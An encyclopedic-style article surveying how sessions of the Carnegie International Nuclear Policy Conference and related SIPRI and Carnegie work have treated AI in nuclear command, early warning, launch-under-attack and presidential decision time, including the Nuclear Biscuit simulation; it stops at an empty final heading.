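# Artificial intelligence and strategic stability at the Carnegie International Nuclear Policy Conference

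## The conference and its sessions relevant to AI and nuclear command

The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a foreign policy think tank in Washington, holds the Carnegie International Nuclear Policy Conference every one to three years. The conference covers nuclear weapons and nuclear energy and usually lasts two days. Officials, researchers, company executives, journalists and students attend, and Carnegie puts the agendas and many recordings online afterwards.

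Several panels have discussed the systems that governments use to detect a nuclear attack and to order one. Armed forces are now considering using artificial intelligence in these systems, but none of the agendas for 2015, 2017, 2019, 2021, 2022 and 2025 has a session devoted to AI in nuclear command. The relevant material is in sessions on the vulnerability of command systems, warning satellites, the minutes a president would have to decide, and new technologies and arms control.

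### Organizers, audience and format

Carnegie's Nuclear Policy Program organizes the conference. Carnegie Endowment's *2025 Carnegie International Nuclear Policy Conference* (2025) lists Jane Darby Menton, a fellow in the program, as the conference's director. Carnegie Endowment's *2015 Carnegie International Nuclear Policy Conference* (2015) reports over 800 experts and officials from more than 45 countries, and Carnegie gave the same figures for 2017 and 2019. William Burns, then Carnegie's president, opened the 2015 meeting by calling it "the year's wonkiest conference." The conference has a separate track for graduate students and people with fewer than five years of experience.

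Carnegie's own program consists of keynotes and panels. Some panels are plenaries, for the whole audience, and others run at the same time as each other, as concurrent sessions. Outside bodies organize the side sessions, which Carnegie labels as such: in 2025 there were four, from the Center for Space Policy and Strategy, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the French Institute of International Relations and the Nuclear Threat Initiative. (The line is a little blurry. In 2022 Harvard's Belfer Center organized a panel on the study of deterrence that has no side-session label.)

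The only 2025 session on nuclear command was a side session, so it is better evidence of its organizer's interests than of Carnegie's priorities. The topics of Carnegie's own panels that year included Russian nuclear threats, missile defense, limited nuclear war and China's buildup.

### Nuclear command, and where AI could enter it

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) refers to the people, procedures, sensors and links through which leaders learn of an attack, decide, and send orders to nuclear forces. Some specialists use the term more narrowly. Slides from a November 2025 plenary of Pugwash (2025), an organization of scientists concerned with nuclear weapons, use "NC3" only for the communications and computing, and call the people, processes and policies "nuclear command and control." The wider sense fits the conference better because its panels are as much about a president's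 choice as about equipment.

In the first stage, early warning, satellites and radars detect a missile attack and officers assess it before the missiles land. A podcast episode from the Mitchell Institute (2024), a US think tank on air power, describes the next steps in the American chain. Sensor data go to the Missile Warning Center, and command centers, including the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, assess the threat. The president, the only person who can order a launch, then chooses among the available options, and the order goes out. *U.S. Space-Based Nuclear Command and Control* (Villarreal Dean, 2023) explains that much of this depends on satellites.

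Lewis, in *Reframing Nuclear De-alerting Debate Towards Maximizing Presidential Decision Time*, puts the flight time of a land-based missile between Russia and the United States at under thirty minutes. The US launch process takes two minutes for land-based missiles and twelve for submarine-launched ones. That leaves at most 28 or 18 minutes, respectively, for detection, assessment, reporting and the president's decision. This limit matters most to a country that wants the option of launch under attack, which means firing its own weapons after it detects an incoming attack and before that attack lands. A government willing to absorb the strike and retaliate later would not face the same deadline.

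Strategic stability is a condition in which nuclear-armed rivals have little incentive to strike first in a crisis or to race for more weapons. Escalation is an increase in a conflict's violence or scope, in the worst case up to nuclear use. Leaders can escalate deliberately, or unintentionally by misreading the other side. Entanglement, which the Carnegie Endowment (2018) defines broadly as interactions between the nuclear and non-nuclear domains, can lead to unintended escalation. For example, if a country attacks a satellite to blind its opponent's conventional forces, and that satellite also watches for nuclear missiles, the opponent may conclude that a nuclear strike is coming.

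As for AI, a speaker at CSIS's *PONI Live Debate*, which a Washington think tank held in January 2025, defined it as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives that people set. That is broad enough to cover very different uses, and four of them matter here:

- In sensing, software could pick out a missile launch from satellite and radar data.
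- In assessment, it could combine those data with other intelligence and estimate whether an attack is real and how large it is.
- In decision support, it could sort information or propose options while a person keeps the decision.
- In attacks on an opponent's systems, it could help to find weak points in command networks, or to locate the hardware behind them.

US officers want AI to help with parts of nuclear command. At a symposium in March 2025, Air Force and Space Force officers discussed using it to speed up decisions and route orders securely, and for more mundane work in maintenance and logistics, according to TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal*. Officials insisted that a machine would never be in a position to decide on nuclear use alone.

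It is unclear whether such tools would make a crisis safer. A warning system that reaches a correct answer sooner gives the president more time, but if it only makes everyone act faster, it could use up that time. Two former US officials discuss this worry in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*. In its report on a workshop about AI in NC3, the Federation of American Scientists noted that nobody had tested the assumed gains in decision time and stability against less risky ways of getting them (FAS 2025).

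### Dates, and the absence of a 2024 conference

The Carnegie Endowment held the Carnegie International Nuclear Policy Conference in Washington on March 11–12, 2019. The next meeting ran online from June 22 to 24, 2021. The conference returned to Washington on October 27–28, 2022, and met there again on April 21–22, 2025.

Carnegie's archive lists no conference in 2024. The best check is the record of the Thérèse Delpech Memorial Award, which Carnegie gives at each conference to someone who has served the nongovernmental nuclear policy community. The earlier winners listed with the 2025 agenda are from 2013, 2015, 2017, 2019, 2021 and 2022, and the next award is for 2025. The 2025 conference page has a web address dated August 2024 because Carnegie put it up early to take registrations, as the older version shows (Carnegie Endowment, *2025 Carnegie International Nuclear Policy Conference*,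 2024).

The 2025 conference seems to have no successor yet. As of October 2026, Carnegie's conference page listed nothing after 2025, and no announcement of a 2027 meeting has turned up. The Nuclear Policy Program scheduled a separate event, the *Jessica T. Mathews New Voices Conference* (Carnegie Endowment, 2026), for July 8, 2026.

### The relevant sessions

The 2015 agenda contains nothing on AI. The closest session is a panel called "Restoring Focus on the Nuclear Mission," about weapon-handling mistakes and personnel problems in the US nuclear force. Human reliability is part of the background to any argument for automation, but the Carnegie Endowment framed the panel around standards and management.

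The Carnegie Endowment's *2017 Carnegie International Nuclear Policy Conference* (2017) took place on March 20–21. Much of it dealt with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which was approaching its fiftieth anniversary. The full session list in Carnegie Moscow Center's *Bridging the Gap* (2017) includes nine concurrent sessions, two of which are relevant to AI and nuclear command. Carnegie Moscow Center's *Cyber Weapons and Strategic Stability* (2017) covered the implications of cyber threats to strategic command-and-control systems and how to prevent or deter them. Carnegie Moscow Center's *Deterrence Challenges* (2017) covered how new technologies, "manned and unmanned," might affect nuclear operations and crisis escalation, and the word "unmanned" is the closest its description comes to mentioning AI.

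The list below adds the later conferences. Its last column gives the records that Carnegie links or provides for on its own pages.

| Year | Session | Moderator | Panelists | Records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Cyber Weapons and Strategic Stability | Michèle Flournoy | Emily Goldman, David Omand, Xu Manshu | Conference videos; no transcript link found |
| 2017 | Deterrence Challenges: New Tensions, New Leaders, and New Technologies | Elaine Bunn | Charles Glaser, Tong Zhao, and a panelist from the European Council on Foreign Relations | Conference videos; no transcript link found |
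| 2019 | Command-and-Control Vulnerability: Are There Solutions to a Growing Problem? | Erin Simpson | Lyu Jinghua, Sergey Rogov, Heather Williams | Conference videos; no transcript link found |
| 2019 | Is Nuclear Deterrence Against Nonnuclear Threats Necessary and Proportionate? | Matthew Harries | Austin Long, Lu Yin, Harald Müller | Conference videos; no transcript link found |
| 2019 | The Future of U.S.-Russia Arms Control | Olga Oliker | Anatoly Antonov, James Miller | Conference videos; transcript |
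| 2021 | New Technologies and the Future of Arms Control | Jane Vaynman | Andrey Baklitskiy, Heather Williams, Wu Riqiang | Video; transcript |
| 2022 | Tick, Tick, Boom? Presidential Decision-making in a Nuclear Attack | Susan Glasser | Alexey Arbatov, Chris Ford, Sharon Weiner | Video; transcript |
| 2025 | Changes to Space-Based Nuclear Command and Control… (side session; title shortened) | Sam Wilson | Pete Hayes, Kaitlyn Johnson, Nivedita Raju | Place for a video on the agenda; no transcript link found |

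Including the two extra panels from 2019 was a judgment call. The arms control panel is included because the Carnegie Endowment listed threats to command-and-control capabilities in its description, and the panel on nonnuclear threats because an attack on a command system is an obvious candidate for such a threat. Both would be left out under a stricter standard. A looser standard would also admit the Stimson Center's 2022 side session on China, India and Pakistan, which was described as covering drone and cyber technologies as challenges to stability.

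The Center for Space Policy and Strategy, which organized the 2025 side session, belongs to The Aerospace Corporation. Panda (2025) notes this affiliation in *Modernizing Nuclear Command and Control in Space* when introducing a podcast interview with Wilson, the center's director for strategy and national security.

None of the eight descriptions mentions artificial intelligence, but that is weak evidence about what people said at the sessions. Sanders (2019), in *What Keeps Nuclear Analysts up at Night?*, reported that AI and cybersecurity were a recurring theme at the 2019 conference. Her article is now easiest to find as a repost on an unrelated blog, so it deserves some caution. Transcripts and recordings can settle what was discussed.

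Despite the gap in the agendas, people involved in the conference have written about the subject elsewhere. Xu Manshu and Lyu Jinghua, from the 2017 and 2019 panels, later wrote about cyber threats to NC3 with Carnegie scholars in *China-U.S. Cyber-Nuclear C3 Stability* (Perkovich, Levite and colleagues, 2021). Austin Long and Carnegie's Ankit Panda, who moderated the 2025 panel on missile defense, wrote the background papers for an expert meeting on AI and nuclear risk. FAS (2026) published the papers with the meeting's findings. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that AI must not replace human judgment in nuclear launches, as *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025) recounts. Carnegie did not build a panel around that agreement at its April 2025 conference, and no reason appears in the published agenda.

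### Two sessions that mention AI for another purpose

Anyone who searches the agendas from 2019 to 2025 for "AI" or "artificial intelligence" will find two sessions, and neither is about nuclear command.

The 2019 side session "More Eyes on More Data" covered how groups outside government monitor nonproliferation agreements. According to the Carnegie Endowment's fuller agenda, this work has grown because of better remote sensing, more trade data, and data analytics that include machine learning. The panelists were a former US intelligence official and members of research organizations such as the Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control and C4ADS, and the session focused particularly on Iran, North Korea and Russia. This monitoring is technically similar to early warning, since both use software to search large amounts of sensor data for signs of nuclear activity, but the deadlines differ.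 An analyst who suspects a hidden enrichment plant has time to order another satellite image and ask a colleague, whereas an officer who sees a possible missile launch has only minutes to assess it.

The other session is a 2025 panel on nuclear energy, "Fission Accomplished… Then What?" Technology companies want reactors to power AI and data centers, and the Carnegie Endowment asked the panel what these companies' role as advocates and financiers would mean for safeguards, safety and the spread of enrichment or reprocessing technology. These security questions concern who can make bomb material and have no bearing on how a nuclear-armed state would detect or respond to an attack.

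### Finding the records

Carnegie gathers past meetings in a collection called "Nuclear Policy Conferences," and the simplest route is to open the page for the year and scroll to the session. What one finds there varies:

- For 2015, Carnegie Endowment marked the panels individually as having video or audio, nearly always with a transcript.
- For 2017, the main page has a section for videos, and a newsletter from the Carnegie Endowment directed readers to the livestreamed panels. Descriptions of single sessions turn up under the web address of the former Carnegie Moscow Center, which is confusing, because the conference took place in Washington.
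- For 2019, there is a link to videos, but only a few sessions have a transcript link.
- For 2021, a drop-down menu leads to the videos and transcripts.
- For 2022, transcripts accompany Carnegie's own panels, while most side sessions have none.
- For 2025, the agenda has places for videos beside most sessions, including the one on space-based command, and no transcript links.

A record of a session may exist even if a link is missing. Carnegie has more than one version of some of these pages, with different amounts of detail, so it is worth searching for a session by its exact title as well as through the conference page.

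## The 2019 panels on command vulnerability and AI

The Carnegie Endowment held two panels in 2019 that were relevant to AI and nuclear command. One, at the March conference, was about attacks on command systems. The other, which had AI in its title, took place at a separate event in September.

Neither panel left much of a public record. Carnegie's agenda has no transcript link for the March panel. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit, posted recordings of three conference panels, all with its own experts, but not of the command panel. Carnegie's page for the September event has no recording or transcript. The best evidence for the March panel is the news article by Sanders, and the best evidence for the September panel is what the panelists and their colleagues published in 2019 and 2020.

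### The March panel

According to Carnegie Endowment's *Command and Control Vulnerability* (2019), the March panel's premise was that command systems may be more vulnerable than the nuclear forces they control. The description lists cyber, anti-satellite and high-precision conventional weapons as threats. It also includes the questions of whether a country's attempts to protect itself could look aggressive to a rival, and whether rivals could manage the danger together.

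Erin Simpson of Northrop Grumman, a defense contractor, moderated. Lyu Jinghua was a visiting scholar in Carnegie's Cyber Policy Initiative, and Heather Williams was a lecturer at King's College London. Sergey Rogov was academic director of the Institute for U.S. and Canadian Studies in Moscow, according to the Russian International Affairs Council.

Lyu described a conflict between nuclear deterrence and cybersecurity. Deterrence depends on telling opponents how powerful a system is, whereas cyber defenders do better if they hide what they can do. A government that explains how it secured its command network helps attackers, but if it says nothing, a rival may wrongly believe that an attack would work.

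Williams argued for some transparency anyway, because every nuclear-armed state is vulnerable to misperception. She was pessimistic about formal agreements and told the audience that "we're approaching a post-arms control world." Rogov said that Russia was ready to extend New START, the treaty limiting US and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, for five years while the two countries negotiated new provisions. Sanders places this remark only in "an earlier panel that day," but the command panel is the only one on the agenda that lists Rogov. The two governments did extend the treaty for five years in February 2021, which allowed more time for talks but did not protect warning satellites.

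Under the heading of command vulnerability, the article also quotes Austin Long, then a nuclear policy adviser to the US Joint Staff. Long was on a different panel, about using nuclear weapons to deter nonnuclear threats. He thought a direct attack on a command system might be unlikely, but might be the one nonnuclear attack a state would answer with nuclear weapons.

### How a conventional attack could look nuclear

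Long's point matters because a country could attack a nuclear command system without meaning to. Suppose two nuclear-armed countries, A and B, are fighting a conventional war. B directs its ships and aircraft through satellites that also watch for nuclear missiles. A tries to slow B's conventional forces by disabling one of the satellites or breaking into the ground station that handles its data.

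B's officers now have a gap in their missile warning, and they can't tell from the damage what A intended. A country planning a nuclear first strike would want to blind its victim first, so B has to consider that possibility. A can deny planning one, but B has little reason to believe an enemy in the middle of a war. B might put its nuclear forces on higher alert or move missiles out of their bases. A must then work out whether B is protecting those missiles or getting ready to fire them.

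James Acton, co-director of Carnegie's Nuclear Policy Program, made the best-known version of this argument about the United States. Russia and China want to be able to disrupt US command systems because US conventional forces are so strong, but some of those systems also support nuclear operations. The Carnegie Endowment's *Escalation Through Entanglement* (2018) explains that strikes on those shared systems could inadvertently turn a conventional war into a nuclear one. The problem is hard to solve by urging caution because the attacker has a good military reason to strike them.

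The description of *Non-nuclear Weapons and the Risk of Nuclear War*, a Carnegie Endowment podcast with the Russian arms control scholar Alexey Arbatov, distinguishes misinterpretation of an attack from a real but unintended threat to the victim's deterrent. A state that has lost an early-warning satellite might fully believe the attacker's explanation and still worry because it can no longer see missiles coming. Better communication could help clear up a misunderstanding, but it would not restore the state's ability to detect a launch.

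Cyberattacks make both problems worse. B may find A's software in its network before the software has done anything, and be unable to tell whether A put it there to collect information or to shut the network down. AI could add another difficulty if B relies on it to interpret surveillance data. Jackie Schneider, speaking on Texas National Security Review's *The Balance of Control and Vulnerability* (2026), warned that the risk of data manipulation grows as surveillance networks become more entangled with AI. If the data were manipulated, B's equipment might seem to work normally while giving its officers false information.

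### Can protection look aggressive?

Carnegie's description of the March panel gives two examples of protective measures that a rival might misread. A country could threaten a nuclear response to attacks on its command system, or it could improve the system technically.

The nuclear threat is the easier one to misread. The Carnegie Endowment noted in its 2019 agenda that every nuclear-armed state except China explicitly reserves the right to answer some nonnuclear threats with nuclear weapons, often without specifying which. A government may intend this only to deter attacks on its satellites, but a rival that plans only conventional attacks will take it as a threat to start a nuclear war. If the rival does not know which satellites the threat covers, it may attack one of them by accident. Publishing a list would reduce that risk but also reveal which satellites are most valuable.

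Technical improvements are more ambiguous. A backup communications link lets a country retaliate after an attack, but it would also help the country keep control of its forces in a nuclear war it had started. A rival can't tell from the equipment alone which use the country intends.

The Soviet system Perimetr, which people often call "Dead Hand," is a good historical test. Its purpose was to guarantee a second strike, meaning nuclear retaliation after the country had already absorbed an attack, even if that attack killed the leadership or cut its communications. Petr Topychkanov, one of the September panelists, described how it works in a chapter for the volume edited by Boulanin (2019), *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*:

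1. A person activates the system, or it activates itself after sensors confirm a nuclear attack.
2. It requests a yes-or-no decision from the General Staff, which consults the president if he or she is alive and reachable.
3. If no answer comes, it sends the request to the "nuclear briefcase," and then to any command center of the missile forces.
4. It starts the retaliation only if it gets no response from any of them.

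Authorized people can cancel the process at any stage, according to Topychkanov. Specialists disagree about how much of this design the Soviet Union put into service. The Soviet Union began developing the system in 1974 and had it running in 1985. Russia froze it in 1995, and a Russian commander confirmed in 2011 that it was operational again.

Perimetr is defensive in principle. It could reduce the pressure to launch quickly, since leaders who trust it need not fear losing the chance to respond if they wait. But according to another chapter in Boulanin's volume, the United States did not know that the system existed, so the Soviet Union could not expect it to make American leaders more cautious. Secrecy deprived a protective system of its deterrent value, which is close to the conflict that Lyu described in March.

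So the answer to the panel's question is yes, at least for nuclear threats and for equipment that would also be useful in a first strike. A promise to leave the other side's command system alone is harder to mistake for aggression. Contributors to Boulanin's volume suggested a similar agreement not to use AI to interfere actively with command systems. Checking compliance would be difficult, because a country can hide software far more easily than missiles.

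### Did speakers raise AI in March?

Sanders lists "emerging technologies like artificial intelligence" among the conference's top concerns. A blog that reposted Sanders's opening paragraph credits the article to "RCD," apparently the news site RealClearDefense, but the original has not been found.

The article describes AI as a recurring theme but does not connect it to any named speaker. The same passage moves directly to cyberattacks, human error and misperception, and the remarks from Lyu, Williams and Long are all about those subjects.

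Another attendee's account, Global Zero's *Five Key Takeaways from "Nuke Fest" 2019* (2019), covers US-Russian relations, the Trump administration's isolation from the policy community, women in the field, Twitter and reasons for hope, but not AI. Global Zero campaigns to eliminate nuclear weapons. Five takeaways from a two-day meeting leave out a lot, so the omission does not show that Sanders was wrong, but it suggests that "top concern" was one reporter's judgment. People probably discussed AI at the conference, but there is no good evidence of who did or what they argued. *The State of Nuclear Weapons in 2019* (Yoshida and Suzuki, 2019) offers another record from those two days, though its interviews took place on the sidelines of the conference.

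### The September event and the SIPRI study

AI was definitely on the program on September 17, 2019. Carnegie Endowment's *New Technologies and Nuclear Risk* (2019) was a morning event in Washington with two panels, one about precision-strike weapons in the hands of US allies and the other called "Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability, and Nuclear Risk." Both drew on studies that the Carnegie Corporation of New York had funded. (The Corporation is a grant-making foundation and a separate body from the Carnegie Endowment.)

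Lora Saalman and Topychkanov came from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and had previously worked with Carnegie. Lindsey Sheppard was an associate fellow at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Toby Dalton, the other co-director of Carnegie's Nuclear Policy Program, probably moderated, but the page lists him only as a speaker.

According to Carnegie's description, the panel would discuss how and why nuclear-armed states might end up in an arms race over machine learning and autonomy. Machine learning produces software that finds patterns in examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote, and autonomy means a machine carries out a task without human input. The summary of Boulanin's volume, which SIPRI had published in May, raises the same question in almost identical words. The volume is therefore a good guide to the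 panel's subject, though it cannot show what anyone said there.

It was part of a two-year SIPRI project that brought together specialists from several regions. Podvig (2019) presented *Nuclear command and control and AI* at one of the project's workshops in New York in May. Saalman (2019) edited a companion volume on East Asia, which came out a month after the Carnegie event. A final report followed in June 2020, with Saalman and Topychkanov among its five authors.

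### What machine learning could do for early warning

Boulanin saw several uses for machine learning in early warning. A surveillance drone could process its own data and pick out unusual troop movements. Software could search for connections across large collections of intelligence, or help predict an opponent's deployment of nuclear forces. If these tools worked, commanders would understand a situation better and might have more time to decide.

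Radar is a more concrete case. In a chapter on US nuclear forces, Page Stoutland explained that large ground-based radars have to distinguish missiles from other objects, such as airplanes and birds. Machine learning might do this better, which could reduce false alarms, but the evidence Stoutland cited for better classification was a study of radar ornithology. Missile warning is probably harder, because it has far fewer real examples to learn from and an adversary may try to deceive the radar.

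No country has recordings of a large nuclear attack, so developers would have to train a missile warning system on missile tests, exercises and simulations. Boulanin described a similar problem in air defense, where traditional software needs examples of each target against every likely background and in every kind of weather. Developers can generate realistic artificial examples, but these may leave out situations they failed to imagine. The system could therefore miss an unusual attack or mistake an unusual rocket launch for an attack.

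An opponent could also supply misleading data on purpose. In data poisoning, someone tampers with the data a system learns from, so that it later misses or misclassifies certain signals. Spoofing targets a system already in use by presenting its sensors with something that makes it give the wrong answer. Stoutland pointed to experiments in which small changes to a stop sign made software mistake it for something else. Some attacks of this kind work even if the attacker has no access to the software.

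Contributors to the volume were judging the AI of 2018 and 2019, and the technology has improved enormously since then. Their general complaints that AI was immature are now more dated than their worry about data. A better model may handle unfamiliar situations more reliably, but nobody can test it against a real nuclear attack beforehand.

Keeping a person in charge is the obvious safeguard, and Boulanin found that nuclear-armed states generally agree they should not automate command and control much further, even where the technology would allow it. The volume's chapter on the cold war compares a nuclear command system to a dumbbell, with warning and response as the weights and human assessment and decision as the bar between them, and concludes that "the weights should not touch."

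AI could reduce the human role without anyone formally removing it. Officers add little to the process if they have no time to check the software's conclusion, or if automation bias leads them to accept it without enough checking. The chapter cites Bruce Blair, a former US missile launch officer, who argued that crews following preset launch instructions were already part of an automated system.

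### Fear of a rival's AI

All of these problems arise only if a country puts AI into its own warning system. The SIPRI study's most interesting argument is that a country that has not done so could still react dangerously to its rival's AI, even if that AI hardly works.

This might happen with submarines, which many nuclear-armed states rely on for a second strike because they are hard to find. Some experts have argued that large numbers of cheap autonomous vessels would end this advantage. Others replied that few of the sensors on such vessels could detect a deeply submerged submarine, that their range is short, and that missile submarines patrol huge areas. Boulanin was closer to the skeptics. He thought a revolution in submarine hunting would need major advances in power, communications and sensors, although drones could already help guard narrow passages.

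A government with only a few submarines might not want to risk its survival on the skeptics being right. It can count a rival's drones but can't easily tell how good their software is. It could respond by building more warheads, keeping its missiles on higher alert, or automating more of the launch process. Michael Horowitz, another contributor to the volume, argued that countries that consider their second-strike forces vulnerable are the most likely to adopt autonomous systems, especially those that speed up decisions or remove humans. The rival would then have to worry about a real change in posture, even though its drones might still be unable to find a submarine.

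Boulanin, Saalman and colleagues (2020) went further in the final report, *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*, arguing that investment in AI could be destabilizing before anyone finishes developing it, even if the AI has no nuclear purpose. AI could also be stabilizing if a weaker country used it to improve its forces and became more confident that it could retaliate, which would make a first strike against that country less attractive.

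The mechanism is plausible, but the study presents it as a hypothetical scenario. Boulanin and colleagues found it hard to imagine AI alone triggering nuclear use, and thought that political tension, lack of communication and poor signaling would matter at least as much. When the report came out, SIPRI quoted Boulanin as saying that nuclear-armed states had "not been transparent" about AI in their nuclear forces. This secrecy makes the argument harder to test and makes it easier for a rival to assume the worst.

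Contributors to the 2019 volume thought that AI mostly worsens existing risks, so many of their remedies are long-standing ones: promises not to use nuclear weapons first, lower alert levels and more exchange of information. Some also proposed a binding agreement to keep humans in control of launch decisions. The final report also proposes concrete limits on AI in nuclear forces and joint work on the risks.

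Much of this faces the difficulty Lyu raised in March. To prove that its AI is harmless, a country may have to reveal how it works, and with that its weaknesses. Regular meetings between military officers, which the cold war chapter recommends, require less disclosure. Officers could explain, without handing over any software, what role they give to automation and what they would never let it do. The chapter's case for such meetings is based partly on Saalman's earlier finding that China and the West understand AI and nuclear deterrence differently.

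## The 2021 and 2022 panels on new technologies and launch decisions

Heather Williams, who had predicted a "post-arms control world" at the 2019 conference, returned in 2021 for a panel on what arms control could do about new technologies. The 2022 conference had a panel on the decision a president faces after learning that missiles are on their way. The second panel is easier to study because one of its speakers, Sharon Weiner, had built a simulation of that decision and used it in research.

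### Arms control for things that are hard to inspect

"New Technologies and the Future of Arms Control" was part of the online conference in June 2021. Jane Vaynman of Temple University moderated, and the speakers were Williams, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Andrey Baklitskiy of MGIMO University in Moscow, and Wu Riqiang of Renmin University in Beijing. In its description of the panel, the Carnegie Endowment listed hypersonic missiles, nuclear-powered propulsion and nonnuclear threats to nuclear forces, and proposed three ways to manage them: treaties, confidence building and transparency, and norms of behavior. The transcript would show whether any speaker brought up AI and which approach each preferred.

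Treaties are poorly suited to software because a country could change it the day after inspectors left. Inspections are awkward even for missiles, and a discussion group for young professionals at the same conference considered the worry that on-site inspections might reveal enough to make an arsenal easier to attack.

Confidence-building measures, such as the meetings between officers that the SIPRI volume recommends, demand less. A rival could not directly check what the officers said about automation, but it could compare their account with what it sees in military exercises. Norms are the easiest to adopt and to break. They probably work better for visible acts, such as destroying a satellite, than for what software does inside a bunker.

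At a March event held by CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, Kerstin Vignard said new binding rules were unlikely in any area of disarmament, including AI. Vignard blamed relations between states and the pandemic, since diplomats were slow to move their negotiations online.

### The Nuclear Biscuit

The 2022 panel, "Tick, Tick, Boom? Presidential Decision-making in a Nuclear Attack," opened with The Nuclear Biscuit, a virtual reality simulation by Weiner, of American University, and Moritz Kütt, of the University of Hamburg's peace research institute, IFSH. The "biscuit" is the card with the codes a US president uses to authenticate a launch order. The other speakers were Alexey Arbatov of the Primakov Institute in Moscow and Chris Ford of the MITRE Corporation, a US research organization. Susan Glasser of the *New Yorker* moderated. The Carnegie Endowment asked them how realistic the simulation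 was, what a president would know, and whether Russia and the United States should keep, change or scrap launch under attack.

*A VR journey into the nuclear bunker offers chilling lessons* (D'Agostino, 2022) describes a virtual reality simulation in which the participant plays the president. An alarm sounds, and an officer leads the participant to a secure facility, where a clock counts down from 15 minutes. The president can choose among retaliatory strikes that would kill between 5 and 45 million people, according to IFSH's *15 Minutes to Save the World*. At the end, a military aide displays the launch codes, and the designers deliberately left unclear what happens next.

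Weiner (2020) explained the reason for the project in *Virtual Reality and Nuclear Crisis Decision Making*. Deterrence theory assumes that leaders can weigh costs and benefits, but research on decision-making finds that people under stress and uncertainty often rely on rules of thumb, past experience and emotion. The simulation tests that assumption by giving the president land-based missiles that the incoming attack will destroy.

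### What the participants did

Weiner and Kütt collected their data in late 2021 from Princeton University students and policy professionals in Washington, according to Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security. They ran one experiment and two "controlled observations," kept transcripts of what participants did in the simulation, and interviewed them afterwards.

Two-thirds of participants launched nuclear weapons, even when warned of uncertainty or a possible false alarm, according to Riles in *Inside the Nuclear Decision*, the page for a podcast interview with Weiner. Kütt gave a more lopsided account in December 2021, saying that most people had picked an escalatory option and "only very few decided not to respond," according to ISPR's *15 minutes to save the world*, a repost of a *Guardian* article. Later participants may have behaved differently, since Kütt was describing the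 results so far, or the two accounts may count responses differently.

The full results would settle this, but no journal article on the experiment has turned up. The Princeton program expected results in 2024. Weiner and Kütt (2025), in *Nuclear Biscuit*, deposited the transcripts in a data archive, delayed their release until December 2025, and listed no related publication. Neither the project page nor the archive entry gives the number of participants, which strongly affects the precision of the two-thirds figure. With 30 randomly chosen participants, the usual 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 50 to 84 percent, and with 150, from about 59 to 74 percent.

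Participants also knew that nobody would die, and very few probably had experience comparable to a president's. The disarmament group Global Zero helped fund the simulation and presented it at the Munich Security Conference in 2020. These are reasons to want the full data, though they don't make the result wrong.

In an abstract for a seminar at Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, Weiner and Kütt concluded that the findings cast doubt on how rationally any US president would respond to an incoming strike. The launch rate alone doesn't support that conclusion, because someone who believes a country must carry out its deterrent threats could calmly choose to retaliate. People changing their minds for reasons that should not matter would be better evidence of irrationality.

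Two survey experiments come closer to this. Weiner tested the effect of explicitly listing not launching as an option. Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible* reports that more people then declined to launch, many of whom would otherwise have picked the strike with the fewest deaths. A president can always decline, but advisers might not mention it. The choices people make in The Nuclear Biscuit may therefore partly reflect which options it lists.

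In the other, larger experiment, Slovic, Peterson, McDermott and colleagues (*When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, 2026) surveyed 2,957 Americans about a fictional ground war with Iran, which the United States could continue or cut short with a nuclear strike on a city. Support for a strike that would kill 100,000 civilians rose when respondents also saw an option that would kill 2 million. Support was also higher for a strike that cut expected US deaths from 8,000 to zero than for one that cut them from 20,000 to 12,000, though both would save 8,000 soldiers. The scenario was a US first strike without time pressure, so the numbers don't carry over to a president under attack. But they suggest that the same facts won't always lead to the same decision.

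### Keep it, change it or end it

Supporters of launch under attack argue that missile silos cannot move and an enemy can target them, but a first strike on them achieves little if the missiles will have been launched before the enemy's warheads land. Opponents reply that submarines at sea would survive and could retaliate later, so the United States is accepting the danger of a rushed decision in order to avoid losing weapons it does not need for retaliation.

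A possible attack on Washington complicates both arguments. IDA, a research organization that works for the Pentagon, considered an attack on the national leadership the most worrisome threat to the time available for a decision. Submarines are of little use if nobody with authority can reach them. This risk is a reason to launch quickly, but it is equally a reason to have better communications and a clear line of succession.

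Weiner has publicly favored at least changing the procedure. In the *Scientific American* article, she wants the president's briefing to give the option not to launch "equal visual and audio support." On the podcast, she also questions why one person should have sole authority, and treats the current nuclear force as a policy choice that the country could revisit. In *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons*, Slovic, Rodriguez Nuesch and Vicente propose printing "do not launch" and "pause and verify" on the same page as the strikes. This seems to be the reform with the fewest drawbacks, since an enemy can't see the president's briefing card and the extra lines therefore probably wouldn't weaken deterrence.

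Before the panel, Ford had written *Maximizing Decision Time for Nuclear Leaders*, which describes two countries that watch each other around the clock and keep some of their nuclear forces on alert. Someone who wants leaders to have more time could favor keeping, changing or ending launch under attack, so the title does not establish Ford's answer to Carnegie's question. Arbatov's earlier Carnegie podcast, on attacks against warning satellites, does not establish his answer either. Readers can check both answers in the panel's transcript.

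### Where the minutes go

The best-sourced figures cover the beginning and end of the process. The table combines them with the countdown in the simulation.

| Step | Minutes | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Flight of a land-based missile between Russia and the United States | Under 30 in total | Lewis |
| Detection, assessment and reaching the president | At most about 13 | What remains after the other steps |
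| Briefing, decision and order | 15 | Countdown in The Nuclear Biscuit |
| Launch of US land-based missiles | 2 | Lewis |
| Launch of US submarine missiles | 12 | Lewis |

The 13-minute figure comes from simple subtraction, on the assumption that the 15-minute countdown ends when the order goes out. It includes no margin for getting the missiles clear of their silos. Even the 15-minute figure may be too high, since the podcast's outline gives the president seven minutes to decide. A missile from a submarine near the coast could arrive sooner than one from Russia. The 12-minute figure for US submarines matters less, because a submarine at sea does not have to fire before the enemy's warheads land.

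### Would faster analysis help?

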